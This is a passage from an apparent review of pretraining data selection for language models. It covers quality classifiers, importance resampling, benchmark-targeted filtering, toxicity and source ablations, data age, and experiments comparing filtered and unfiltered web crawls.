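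Equal removal rates don't rule out harm either. Suppose a filter for educational style keeps 20% of the pages about an illness and 20% of all other pages. An audit by subject would show no difference. But if the surviving pages are mostly encyclopedia entries and the rejected ones are mostly patients' own accounts, a model trained on the result will have seen little of how patients describe their symptoms. Whether it understands those descriptions less well depends on how much it can carry over from other text, which removal rates don't measure. Finding out requires training models on the filtered and unfiltered data and testing them on the kind of text the filter removed.

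## Training experiments: what the data are selected to resemble

To test whether filtering harms a model, researchers keep the pool of documents, the model's size and the number of training tokens the same and change only the rule for selecting documents. Every rule favors text that resembles some target, such as a set of good documents or the questions in a benchmark. Models usually do well on tests close to that target, so developers can learn more about unforeseen use from tests that played no part in the selection.

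### How a quality classifier ranks documents

A quality classifier learns to tell a small reference set of good documents from random documents in the pool, and many developers assume that it then finds the pool documents most like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. Write p_HQ(x) for how common a document x is in the reference set (HQ stands for high quality) and p_LQ(x) for how common it is in the pool. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and sees equal numbers of both, its score is

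s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

The score rises with the ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x), so the classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the pool. A kind of text can make up half of the reference set and still rank low if it is also very common in the pool.

In this invented example, a developer has a reference set made up of three kinds of text and a pool that also contains spam:

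| Kind of text | Reference set | Pool | Ratio | Top 45% of pool | Top 5% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 30% | 1% | 30 | 2% | 20% |
| Instructions | 20% | 4% | 5 | 9% | 80% |
| Conversation | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 89% | 0% |
| Spam | 0% | 55% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Keeping the top 45% removes only the spam, which brings the data closer to the reference set. Keeping the top 5% also removes all the conversation, which is half of the reference set. If a model learned the selected distribution perfectly, its loss on the reference set would exceed the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_HQ log(p_HQ / p_selected). This excess falls from 1.45 for the whole pool to 0.66 for the top 45%, but is infinite for the top 5% because the model would give conversation a probability of zero.

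Nait Saada and colleagues found the same U-shape in real models. They filtered a large web crawl with classifiers built on several reference sets, kept various shares of the crawl, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy's own questions, where it kept falling. For two of the sets, the strictest filters left loss higher than no filter did. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter also lowered accuracy, probably because the selected pages were too specialized.

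To find the source of the rising loss, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring tenth was also closest in meaning to the ARC-Easy questions. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that tenth improved its ARC-Easy results, but the same amount of training on the full reference set did not. They conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that in doing so it also neglects the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web pages.

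They also report that filtered data can work better than the reference set used to filter it. They used the 20% of the crawl that scored highest against OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as a new reference set big enough to train on. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% chosen by a second classifier, built from the same set, reached 53.8%. But the new reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares loose filtering with strict filtering. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of real OpenOrca answers.

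Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a model gets worse at the kind of text a filter removes. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if training on the first gives a lower loss on the second than training on the second itself. This can happen because training is never perfect and some data are easier to learn from. When they damaged documents by shuffling their words, training on less damaged data mostly helped with more damaged data. But training on text the classifier scored highly was not generally the better way to predict low-scoring text, so users who write like the rejected pages may be better served by a model that has seen such pages. The experiment measured only prediction loss, and a model that predicts informal text less well doesn't necessarily give worse answers to it.

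### Matching the reference set

A developer who does want data like the reference set can use the same ratio to sample documents. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces DSIR, which counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document to estimate its probability under the target and under the pool. DSIR then draws documents at random with probability proportional to the ratio, instead of keeping everything above a cutoff. In the invented example, explanations would make up 1% × 30 = 30% of the sample, instructions 4% × 5 = 20%, and conversation 40% × 1.25 = 50%, as in the reference set. Rare kinds of text limit the size of the sample. Explanations are 1% of the pool and have to be 30% of the sample, so the sample can't exceed about 3.3% of the pool without repeating them.

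Whether matching works better than a cutoff seems to depend on the target. Nait Saada and colleagues compared the quality classifier with CRISP, a resampling method similar to DSIR. With OpenOrca as the reference set, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy's own questions as the reference set, CRISP also gave higher accuracy. Results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that matching helps when the target is the task itself. They further trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, on data selected for each of eight tasks, using texts from the task as the target. Across eight selection methods, average results had a correlation of 0.82 with how much closer the data came to the target.

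The two papers' results differ for general-purpose targets. When Xie and colleagues trained models from scratch with Wikipedia and books as the target, the models trained on data selected by DSIR averaged 82.3% on the GLUE language tests, compared with 81.5% for the documents with the highest classifier scores and 80.3% for a random sample. One possible reason for the difference between the papers is that Xie and colleagues' pool, the Pile, had already been through a quality filter. If a cutoff helps mainly by removing noise, it would help less on data that had already been filtered. The two papers also used different kinds of model and different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better in general.

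Xie and colleagues also measured what happens when the developer selects data for the wrong task. For each of the eight tasks, they trained a model on the data selected for that task and tested it on the other seven. The tasks cover computer science papers, biomedicine, news and reviews, with two tasks in each field.

| Data selected for | Average F1 score over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| The task itself | 83.8 |
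| The other task in the same field | 82.9 |
| Tasks in other fields | 81.2 |
| Nothing (random sample) | 82.6 |
| No further training | 82.2 |

Compared with a random sample, a guess in the right field gained only 0.3 points, and a guess in the wrong field lost 1.4, which was worse than giving the model no further training. The worst guess for each task lowered scores by 6% on average compared with the right one, and by 30% on detecting extremely partisan news. These models kept training on one narrow selection after their general training, so the figures probably overstate the danger for a model trained on broad data from the start.

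### Selecting for benchmarks

Most developers choose a filter by training models on its output and checking their benchmark scores, so benchmarks guide the selection even when nobody names them as the target. Li and colleagues, for example, tested several sets of good examples in this way before settling on the ones for DCLM-Baseline, the filter from *DataComp-LM*. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, made the target explicit. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has three steps:

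1. They turn benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million documents from the pool into embeddings. For the main experiments they used over 14,000 questions, taken only from the parts of the benchmarks that are meant for training.
2. Each question ranks the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it, so a document that closely matches one question beats one that loosely matches hundreds.
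3. They train a fast classifier to recognize the top tenth of the sample, run it on the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring documents, normally 10% of the tokens.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters at different amounts of compute, and fitted curves to the results. They first selected data to resemble ten standard benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school science, common sense and language understanding. Reaching the same average accuracy took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute with the best existing filters as with BETR, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered data. The advantage over unfiltered data ranged from 10.4 times on ARC-Easy to 1.8 times on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents, and less when a skill depends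 on language in general.

They then tested whether the gains carried over to 39 other benchmarks, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Selection | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, for the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, for the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, selecting for the ten benchmarks gained 1.7 points on them and lost 2.1 on the other 39. The loss is notable because the ten cover quite different subjects, and many researchers use much the same ones to judge whether a dataset is good in general. However, DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage on the 39, because they come from the test suite that Li and colleagues assembled, and the same group used benchmark results to choose DCLM-Baseline's filter.

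Selecting data for the 39 benchmarks gave a more encouraging result. Training on these data produced a score of 65.0 on the ten benchmarks that were not targeted, slightly above DCLM-Baseline and well above the 63.3 for unfiltered data. Selecting for a varied set of benchmarks can therefore improve performance on others too.

Models did much worse when their training data were selected for a narrow target. Mizrahi and colleagues also selected data for each of the ten benchmarks separately and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens. Five of the selections are below. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of an everyday scene, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

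| Benchmark targeted | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each model did best on its own target. On MMLU, the model trained for HellaSwag scored little above 25, the score expected from guessing. Unfiltered data averaged 56.0 at this scale, and five of the ten single-benchmark selections fell below that.

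Selecting for a type of document instead of a benchmark gave equally uneven results. Training on text resembling GitHub code gave an average of 52.3 on the ten benchmarks, and text resembling scientific papers gave 52.6, both worse than no filter. None of the ten tests programming, so the result for code-like text shows only that it is bad for these benchmarks. Text resembling Wikipedia, which developers have often used as a standard of quality, gave 55.9, practically the same as no filter. Selecting text that resembled the good examples behind DCLM-Baseline gave 60.2, and selecting for the 39 varied benchmarks gave 60.9.

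Mizrahi and colleagues tested how much the variety of targets matters by adding the 39 benchmarks gradually, in two random orders. Results on the ten held-out benchmarks changed little between one and five targets, then rose steadily as they added more. A developer who doesn't know the eventual use therefore has some reason to select for many different tasks, and a handful may not be enough.

Datasets with similar scores can also differ greatly in content. DCLM-Baseline and the selection for the 39 benchmarks did almost equally well on both sets of tests, yet they agreed on only 32% of the documents they ranked in the top tenth. The two BETR selections agreed on 47% and produced models with different strengths. A developer can't assume that models trained on two datasets with equal benchmark scores will behave alike in use.

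### Other evidence on benchmark targeting

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, reached a more favorable conclusion about selecting for a few benchmarks. They trained a small language model, fine-tuned a copy on questions from the target tasks, and kept the documents whose probability rose most from the original to the copy. Like a quality classifier, the method ranks documents by a ratio of probabilities. They selected data for eight question-answering tasks, then tested a model trained on those data on six other tasks, comparing it with one trained on ten times as much randomly chosen data. They concluded that the selected data were not overfit to the eight selection tasks.

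The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their data with a random sample, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues report a loss relative to a strong general filter. Data selected for a few benchmarks can be better than random data for other tasks and still be worse than data selected more broadly.

How a filter measures similarity to its target also matters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares BETR, which uses embeddings, with a filter that uses cross-entropy between the text and the benchmarks. Both filters selected data for the same seven benchmarks, and the paper also reports results on four others. For 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, BETR averaged 60.6 on the targeted benchmarks and the cross-entropy filter averaged 61.9. The reported averages over all eleven benchmarks imply scores of about 39.5 and 43.4 on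 the four untargeted ones. The cross-entropy filter's lead was therefore about three times as large on the untargeted benchmarks, which a developer who looked only at the targeted ones would have missed.

Selecting for several tasks at once reduces the gain on each. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a selection method that beat random data by 4.9% on average when it targeted one benchmark at a time. With a mixture of targets, the gain was 3.1%, only 0.6% more than that of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was not given any benchmark to match. Explicit targeting seems to offer less improvement over an ordinary quality filter when a developer has to allow for more uses.

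### How strict a filter should be

Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best cutoff depends on how much compute goes into training. They selected for the ten standard benchmarks and kept the top 3%, the top 10%, the top 30% or all of the tokens. Keeping 3% worked best for models trained with about 10^20 arithmetic operations and 10% for models trained with about 10^22. For 10^23, the best choice was 30%. They summarize the trend as

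best share to keep, in percent = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share by about 1.8. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 and 22% at 10^23, which differs a little from the figures above because they tried only four shares.

Their explanation is that small models need carefully chosen text, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. This fits the account of mixtures in which domains compete for a model's limited capacity. It also means a filter chosen with small trial models is likely to be too strict for the full-size model.

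The figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation, because the curves come from models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 operations. The curves also assume that model size and the amount of data grow together. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the size fixed and trained for longer, as many developers do, the best share rose much more slowly. They also assumed an unlimited supply of documents, but the top 10% of one of their pools contains only 630 billion tokens, and large models now train on more than 15 trillion. They chose the best share by its results on the targeted benchmarks. For other uses, the best filter might be looser at every scale, but they didn't measure this.

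### Quality, toxicity and sources

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) examined several curation decisions in one set of experiments. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one property of the data at a time, and then fine-tuned and tested them. The training runs were too expensive to repeat, so small differences in the results may be due to chance.

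They filtered C4 for quality with the classifier Google used for its PaLM model, and for toxicity with Perspective, a service that estimates whether people would find a comment abusive or obscene. They also reversed each filter, removing the documents rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity.

| Documents removed | Share of data left | Change in question-answering results |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
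| Lowest quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stricter | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may lower results simply because it leaves less data. But the stricter quality filter removed slightly more data and still improved results, so the kind of text removed must also matter. Books are part of the explanation, because in the Pile they score high on quality but also contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources.

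Toxicity filtering also favors some uses over others. Models trained on heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing toxicity. Models trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed recognized it best. A company building a children's tutor and one building a moderation tool would therefore want opposite filters, and the developer of a general-purpose model may supply both companies. Longpre and colleagues recommend training for recognition and using later methods, such as instruction tuning, to control what the model writes.

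Using the quality filter to remove low-quality documents improved performance most on academic and biomedical questions, even though text in those fields scored low on quality. Performance on questions based on books got slightly worse, although books scored high. A developer couldn't have predicted from the scores which users would benefit.

To study sources, Longpre and colleagues removed one part of the Pile at a time:

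| Source removed | Share of data left | Academic questions | Biomedical questions | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73% | −5.9 | −4.6 | −4.9 |
| Books | 93% | −1.6 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.5 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Academic papers | 87% | +2.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Code | 81% | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Removing web pages from the training data lowered performance on academic questions, while removing academic papers improved it. Longpre and colleagues think this is because web pages and books cover so many topics that they include much of what academic questions require. But performance on biomedical questions depended most on biomedical papers, so broad data didn't replace every specialized source. The researchers recommend keeping as many sources as possible when a model is meant to handle many tasks.

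Code made up 19% of the data, and removing it lowered the average by only 0.2, but none of the questions requires programming.

### The age of the data

Longpre and colleagues' experiment on the age of training data bears most directly on future use, because people always use a model after its developers have collected the data. They trained one model on each of four versions of C4, from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model separately on each available year of five datasets of news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested each fine-tuned model on every year.

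Results fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test. The effect was statistically significant on all five datasets and ranged from 0.23 to 0.73 points. If it is linear, a model whose pretraining data are four years old would lose between one and three points on these tasks. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered results by much more, 2.84 points. But fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test didn't remove the effect of old pretraining data.

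Results worsened when the test was either older or newer than the pretraining data, and they fell faster when it was newer. For example, the 2022 model did worse than earlier models on tests from the Obama years. Collecting the newest possible data therefore gives worse results for someone who studies older texts. It can also distort comparisons between models, because those trained on older data have a slight advantage on old benchmarks.

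The effect was much smaller in models with 20 million parameters, at 0.08 points a year. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such small models can't use subtle differences between periods. If so, larger models may lose more than 0.41 points a year, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiments with BETR, DSIR and quality classifiers didn't vary the age of the data, so they don't test this result. Many current systems can look up recent documents, which may make up for missing facts, though Longpre and colleagues caution that this creates other problems.

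### From held-out benchmarks to unknown use

Developers often treat good results on held-out benchmarks as evidence that a dataset will suit unforeseen uses, which would be sound if benchmarks were a random sample of uses. Suppose a developer drew 39 tasks at random from everything people will do with a model, and one dataset beat another on all 39. If the second dataset matched or beat the first on 7.4% or more of uses, the chance of this result would be at most 5% (0.926^39 = 0.05). The developer could be fairly confident that the first dataset was better for over 92% of uses, without knowing what most of them were.

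But benchmarks are themselves a selected sample. Researchers tend to write tests with short answers that a program can mark, often in English, and on subjects for which questions already exist. A long conversation about a family dispute is very unlikely to become a benchmark. As with a filter that removes a whole group, reweighting the existing tests or adding more like them cannot make up for what is missing.

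The BETR results show that the problem arises even between two sets of public English-language tests, and real use may differ from either set more than the sets differ from each other. But models trained on data selected for the 39 tests also did well on the ten, so held-out results are some evidence of how a model will perform in use, particularly when the tests are varied and later use resembles them.

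A benchmark also stops being held out once its results influence the choice of data. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained models to refine a fine-tuning dataset, using one group of benchmarks as a guide. Results improved on both that group and a second group they had kept apart, but more on the first. The second group's tests were harder, which accounts for part of the difference. The researchers defend the practice by arguing that they couldn't have improved the dataset without some measure of progress.

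Studies that move to new data or altered tasks often find larger drops, though they concern later stages of training, not the selection of pretraining data. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), two models that read chest X-rays scored 0.755 and 0.346 on CheXpert, a widely used collection. On another collection, their scores fell by 61% and 30%, reducing the first model's lead from 0.41 to about 0.05. The paper attributes this to models learning patterns specific to CheXpert. Differences in how the two collections label diseases could also contribute.

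*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a similar test for coding, in which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. Success rates fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, but users' programs will also differ from the published tasks.

Developers can make benchmarks more representative if they know something about what users want. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) weights benchmarks so that their combined score ranks models in the same order as a set of preferences for helpful or honest answers. The weighted score ordered more than 70% of model pairs correctly and did far better than a plain combination of all the benchmarks. The same tests can therefore favor different models, and different training data, depending on their weights. Learning the weights requires preference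 data, which a developer can get before a first release only from users of other systems or from models that imitate human judges.

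## Training experiments: how much data to discard

Discarding a poor page saves the compute needed to train on it, but also removes whatever the page covered, which some later user may need. The saving matters most to a developer with only enough compute to train on a fraction of the pool. A developer with enough to train on all of it gains less, because after strict filtering the model has to train on the same few pages repeatedly. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share to keep rises with compute even when the supply of documents is unlimited. In the experiments below, the supply is limited.

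### Repeating clean data

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that when Common Crawl was filtered with increasing strictness, aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that a quality score only approximates what developers want, so selecting too strongly for it harms their actual goal.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best cutoff also depends on the length of training. They trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned images, either unfiltered or cut to a tenth by the rule used to build LAION, a public image dataset. When training lasted for 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained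 on the filtered data had seen each example about 35 times, while one trained on the unfiltered pool had seen each three or four times.

Their formula for the error after n examples is a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a larger negative value means faster learning. Each repetition weakens b:

b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the number of repetitions that halves b. The best tenth of the pool started at b = −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at −0.10. If τ were 4, the best tenth would be down to −0.09 on its fifth pass, and the model would learn more from fresh examples in the fourth-best tenth. The fitted curves predict the highest ImageNet accuracy from keeping the top 10% for up to 100 million examples of training, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The training lengths at which the best fraction changes may be different for other pools. CLIP learns by comparing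 examples with each other, so a larger pool offers disproportionately more comparisons and may tolerate more repetition.

For language models, Muennighoff and co-authors found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to about four passes worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether strictly filtered text is worth repeating more often. They compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through the RefinedWeb-style dataset it was filtered from, which is ten times larger. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens.

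Ten passes through the clean data beat the looser dataset only after weight decay was doubled. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, which limits memorization. At its usual strength, ten passes scored 48.9 on the scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 55.0 for one pass through ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text. Doubling the penalty raised the score for ten passes to 52.3. Fang and colleagues caution that if data were much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes through the looser dataset would probably work better.

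They saw a similar shift when choosing individual documents. When they needed 138 billion tokens and had 3.8 trillion to choose from, taking one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents worked best. Repeating the best documents and including more of the mediocre ones worked better when they had only 280 billion to choose from.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues studied the case that Fang and colleagues had left open, in which compute is plentiful and data is scarce. They wanted to find the lowest loss each dataset allows at any model size and training length. Their paper's title, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, refers to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that simple methods that make better use of growing compute eventually outperform those built on human insight.

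Training even once on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would be too expensive for anyone, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens. They applied five filters to the sample separately, which left between 14 million tokens (the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline) and 338 million (the stop-word filter). They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the sample and on each filtered version, for many different durations, and tuned the weight decay.

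With the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text had still not caught up with four of the five filtered sets after 100 billion tokens of training, about 150 passes through the pool, and there was no sign in its curve that it would. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually beat all five filtered sets, sooner with larger models. It went from the worst choice at the smallest compute budgets to the best at the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37.

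The English filter kept 28% of the tokens, so the unfiltered pool contained the same English pages plus 480 million tokens that a classifier had rejected as not English enough. Although the tests were all in English, a large enough model did better on them when trained on the unfiltered pool.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is less fair, because 14 million tokens is very little text for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore also trained on 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times what the filter would leave from this pool, but training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

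### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random sequences of invented words, drawn from a set of 10,000 that were three to eight letters long. The other was more Common Crawl documents, with each document's words shuffled. At the extreme, shuffled documents outnumbered the original text eight to one.

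Random words and shuffled documents both raised the loss of the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the loss with random words was nearly as low as with the original pool, and adding a small amount (20% of the pool) helped slightly. Shuffled documents helped more. After about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled text except the eight-to-one mixture had reached a lower loss than the original pool.

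The shuffled documents came from outside the pool, so they contained new information, and their benefit doesn't show that junk is good for models. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The experiment shows that a large model can extract this information without learning to write in random order. However, the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where a model can't yet tell whether the words will be in order.

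### Why size might matter

A simple theoretical model in the same paper offers an explanation. The learner is a linear model that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. It faces several tasks, each of which needs one unit of the model's capacity (its rank). The tasks have inputs that don't overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. Mohri and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error is

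σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

where r is the model's capacity and the σ² terms measure how much each independent part of the combined problem contributes to the error if the model ignores it, from largest to smallest.

Suppose two junk tasks make up 40% and 30% of the data and two useful tasks make up 20% and 10%, all equally hard and with unrelated answers. A model with the capacity to learn only two tasks lowers its average error most by learning the junk tasks, because they make up most of the data. Filtering out the junk would let it learn both useful tasks instead. A model with the capacity for four tasks learns all of them, so filtering doesn't help it. The accounts of data mixtures describe the same competition for limited capacity.

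The proof assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk might stop doing harm but not why training on rejected pages lowered the loss. It also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. If two documents answer the same question differently, extra model capacity can't stop them from interfering with each other.

### The forecast for the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. To save compute, they compared the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb-style cleaning. The table shows roughly when the unfiltered pool overtook the cleaned version with the 1-billion-parameter model. The last column uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

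| Pool | Passes needed | Tokens of training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

A pool 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes. The 80-million-parameter model overtook the results from cleaned data on the smallest pool but, according to the fitted curves, never would have on the largest.

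Extending this to 240 trillion tokens requires an assumption about how model size grows with the pool. Two assumptions, a fixed 600 training tokens per parameter and a fixed four passes through the pool, both gave a crossing point near 10^30 operations. But they imply very different models. With 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train one with about 174 trillion parameters.

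Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The forecast of 10^30 is 2,000 times as large. An unofficial guess in the forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* is 1.3 × 10^27 for one 2026 model, and the forecast would still be nearly 800 times that. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI (2026) expects such trends to continue through 2030. At that rate, compute grows 2,000-fold in 4.7 years, so a run of 10^30 operations would come around 2030, counting from Grok 4's release in 2025. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10^29 operations in 2030.

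The crossing point is much less certain than these dates. The full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool tested, and the 1-billion-parameter run in the last row of the table used less than a billionth of the forecast compute. Some of the crossing points used in the forecast were themselves extrapolated from runs that ended before the curves crossed. Agreement between two fits to the same few points is weak evidence for so large an extrapolation. The forecast also covers only RefinedWeb-style cleaning, so a better filter could keep its advantage for longer.

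### What the tests leave out

The main measure was average loss on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered English web text, and Cosmopedia, which is synthetic text in an educational style. These tests should favor filtered training data, so it is more impressive that training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. But the tests don't include the kinds of text that filters remove, such as pages in Turkish or hasty forum replies. A model that has seen such text would presumably predict it better, so the tests may understate the harm from filtering. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers, since Nait Saada and colleagues saw loss and accuracy move in opposite directions. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern as the losses, with much more noise.

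False text is a bigger gap. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France to learn it, whatever its size. In an appendix they analyze a model that answers a question by taking a vote among similar training examples. If P is the share of the vote for the right answer, filtering changes it to

P / (P + (1 − P) × f/t)

where t is the share of correct examples that the filter keeps and f the share of incorrect ones. Filtering helps only if f is smaller than t. Suppose P is 90%. A filter that keeps half of the correct examples and a tenth of the incorrect ones raises it to 98%. Now suppose the correct examples are mostly hasty forum posts and the incorrect ones are polished articles, so that a filter for style keeps 2% of the former and 5% of the latter. P falls to 78%. A quality classifier could therefore make a model less accurate on some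 subjects, and the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues audited did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

To estimate how common false text is, they searched the crawl for documents related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0.00. These are exam questions with settled answers and rare keywords, chosen to make the search practical. The ratio could be much worse for health rumors or contested elections, or where someone has planted false pages.

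Duplicates are also much rarer in a small random sample than in the full crawl, so the "unfiltered" pool in these experiments is closer to a deduplicated crawl. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this changes their general conclusion, because their runs repeat the data anyway. But their runs repeat everything equally, whereas a crawl repeats whatever websites happened to copy. When Fang and colleagues shrank DCLM-Baseline while preserving its groups of duplicates, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 34.1, compared with 44.4 for one trained on a plain random sample of documents.

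The experiments also included no fine-tuning and used only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. The crawl dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

### Other results from 2026

No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared yet, but several other 2026 papers bear on the question. The one that fits least comfortably is from ByteDance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, ranked English web documents by quality and trained models on different blends of the tiers. They model the information a model gets from a document seen T times as

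I × (1 − e^(−λT))

where I is everything the document has to offer and λ depends on the size of the model. If λ were 0.2, the first pass would yield 18% of I, ten passes 86% and sixteen passes 96%. The last six passes together would yield about half as much as the first. In a comparison of two models with 850 million parameters, the one that saw the top 5% of documents sixteen times ended with a higher loss than the one that saw them ten times.

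Yet the best blend Liu and colleagues found for a 2.5-billion-parameter model was still very strict. It drew 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents, 49% from the next 15% and 1% from the next 20%, and excluded the rest. This is consistent with the result for unfiltered data. They normally trained on as many tokens as the source contained, the equivalent of one pass, and the cleaned data was also ahead at that stage in the experiments on the 10-billion-token pool. They measured results on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, where such filtering tends to help. All their blends left out the lowest fifth of documents, so they never tested training on all of them.

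*Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to keep the lower-quality documents but label each one with its quality tier. Training on the top tier alone made results worse beyond about 10^21 operations, probably because the model had used up that tier and begun to overfit. Including the labeled lower tiers improved results at every compute budget, and by more at larger ones. Every version had the labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of keeping the extra text. However, the method was meant to improve performance in a chosen domain, and the results cover only two benchmarks.

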